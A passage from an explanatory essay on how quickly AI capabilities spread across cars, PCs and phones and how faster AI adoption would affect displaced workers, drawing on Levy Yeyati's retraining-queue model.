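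Suppose the capability arrives by update, the law permits it on 80% of the cars that have it, and drivers use it on 70% of those. Drivers then use it on 56% of the cars that have it (0.8 × 0.7), so about 45% of the fleet must have it before they use it on a quarter of all cars. The update brings it to 27% of the fleet, and replacement adds the remaining 18 points in 3.2 years. The next table changes one input at a time to show which matters most.

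| Input | Value assumed | Years if the value is halved | Years if it is raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with suitable hardware at release | 30% | 5.7 | Under 1 (at 50% or more) |
| Suitable cars that get the update | 90% | 5.7 | 2.7 (at 100%) |
| Share of the fleet replaced each year | 5.5% | 6.4 | 1.6 (at 11%) |
| New cars that have the capability | 100% | 6.4 | Already at the maximum |
| Permitted share | 80% | 11.3 | 1.6 (at 100%) |
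| Share in use | 70% | 11.3 | 0.8 (at 100%) |

Halving permission or use delays the date most, because both affect every car, including those not yet bought. The hardware share at release affects only the starting point. With permission at 40%, 89% of cars would need the capability before drivers used it on a quarter of them. The 11.3 years also depend on owners scrapping only cars without the capability. If they scrap cars at random, it takes almost 35 years, because the last old cars take so long to disappear.

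A higher share of suitable hardware at release has the largest effect in the other direction. If the share is 50%, the capability meets the target as soon as the rollout ends. No other change in the table that has often happened in practice saves as much time. To replace cars twice as fast, for example, Americans would have to buy about 32 million a year.

A forecaster should therefore spend more time on permission, use and existing hardware than on predicting car sales. The last table also suggests that the two sides mostly disagree about its bottom two rows. Patel and the AI Futures Project expect very capable AI to raise the share in use quickly, for example by learning each firm's methods itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect both shares to rise at the speed of human institutions.

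### When a jump is possible

A capability can go from almost no machines to half of them within a year only if suitable hardware spreads before the software exists. If 90% of suitable machines get the update, at least 56% of all machines must be suitable on the day of release for the capability to be available on half of them. For people to use it on half, at the rates of permission and use assumed above, nearly every machine would have to be suitable.

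The hardware therefore has to go into new machines for years beforehand. If every new machine has it and owners scrap only machines without it, reaching 56% of machines in use takes about 10 years for American cars, 3.7 years for Windows PCs and just over 3 years for iPhones. Apple's delay in releasing its new Siri gave the iPhone hardware about that long to spread.

Companies seldom pay for hardware with no immediate purpose, so a jump in AI use is more likely when they have already installed the hardware for another reason. Carmakers did this with the forward-facing cameras that support both emergency braking and lane warnings.

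Better software can also make old hardware suitable. Suppose 30% of cars can hold a 4-gigabyte AI model and 60% can hold a 2-gigabyte one. If engineers halve the model's size without making it worse, the share of cars that can hold it doubles, even if nobody buys a new car. A regulator's approval can have a similar effect, because one decision can allow millions of machines to use software they already have.

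A forecaster can measure much of this before a release. Headline processor speeds can mislead, so they would first find out which part of the hardware limits the software, such as memory bandwidth in Teslas or memory size in iPhones. They would then count the machines that have enough of it, using registration records for cars, shipments by model for phones and technical data that apps collect. The Highway Loss Data Institute already makes such counts for vehicle safety features.

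The required amount is harder to estimate because the finished software does not exist yet. Researchers can shrink the best current model until it runs on old machines and measure how often it fails at the task. If it fails too often, they can estimate how much smaller good models become each year. The share of machines that received the last major update within three months is a reasonable guide to the share that will get the next one.

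Manufacturers' claims that their hardware is sufficient are weak evidence. A company that has not finished its software cannot know what the software will need, and it sells more machines if buyers believe the machines are ready. Tesla's promises about Hardware 2 and Hardware 3 were both wrong.

Heavy spending by AI companies is only slightly better evidence for their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing most often predict the fastest progress, so their spending does not independently confirm their predictions. Companies may also spend because they fear falling behind. A maker's promise would be stronger evidence if the maker had set aside money to replace inadequate hardware for free.

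Users can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. Developers in METR's first experiment believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had slowed them down. Independent tests on old machines are therefore better evidence than advertising or customers' praise.

### What a faster transition does to workers

How fast AI spreads matters even to people who agree on how much work it will eventually do. In *Too fast to adjust*, the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati (2026) models two transitions that automate the same amount of work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slower transition and 4.4 years in the faster one.

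In his model, workers who lose their jobs join a queue for retraining, and the system can get only a limited number into new jobs each year. With no queue, this takes a worker about nine and a half months on average. When the queue is long, workers wait longer and large groups finish at about the same time, which lowers wages in the jobs they move to. Workers occasionally get the chance to leave the labour force instead, for example by retiring early or going on disability benefits, and they take it if staying in the queue is worth less to them.

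The table shows his main comparison. The rows for the peak and for the whole workforce follow from his formulas and results.

| | Slower transition | Faster transition |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10% to 90% of final adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Workers who lose their jobs, share of workforce | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Job losses in the peak year, share of workforce | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Most workers the system can move into new jobs per year | 2.6% | 2.6% |
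| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8% | 26% |
| The same people as a share of the whole workforce | 2.5% | 8.2% |

At its peak, the faster transition displaces workers more than three times as fast as the system can help them. Yet neither transition is abrupt by the thresholds used for machines. Adoption takes 7.3 years to rise from 10% to 50% of its final level in the slower case and 2.2 years in the faster one.

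The results depend on Levy Yeyati's assumptions that AI eventually automates 35% of the work people do, that a tenth of this has already happened and that every automated task displaces workers. He sets the system's capacity equal to the peak of job losses in the slower transition. He adjusted the model to produce the 8% figure, using a 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced American workers, so that figure is not a prediction. He uses studies of unemployment benefits to set how strongly workers react when staying in the queue becomes less worthwhile, and he assumes that a quarter of those reactions are permanent.

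His main caveat is that nobody has measured how many workers a country can retrain and place each year. At half the assumed capacity, 24% of displaced workers leave in the slower transition and 45% in the faster one. AI tutors, which the model omits, might raise capacity. AI could also displace far fewer people than he assumes. So far, about as many American firms say AI has increased their staff as say it has reduced it.

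Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that speeding up the transition is worthwhile if AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%, counting the value of free time to those who stop working. If only economic output is counted, the gain has to be at least 12%. He compares these thresholds with OECD estimates of the gains, which range from about 4% to 9%. The 7.2% threshold falls to 3.8% if AI automates 25% of work and rises to 9.9% if it automates 45%.

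Firms have little reason to slow down, because they do not pay the full cost of adding to the queue. In the slower transition, each worker displaced at the peak costs the other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, compared with 0.46 years for a worker displaced five years later. A firm could therefore gain by automating at the peak even if waiting would be better for society. Doubling the system's capacity would cut the cost at the peak to 0.31 years of earnings.
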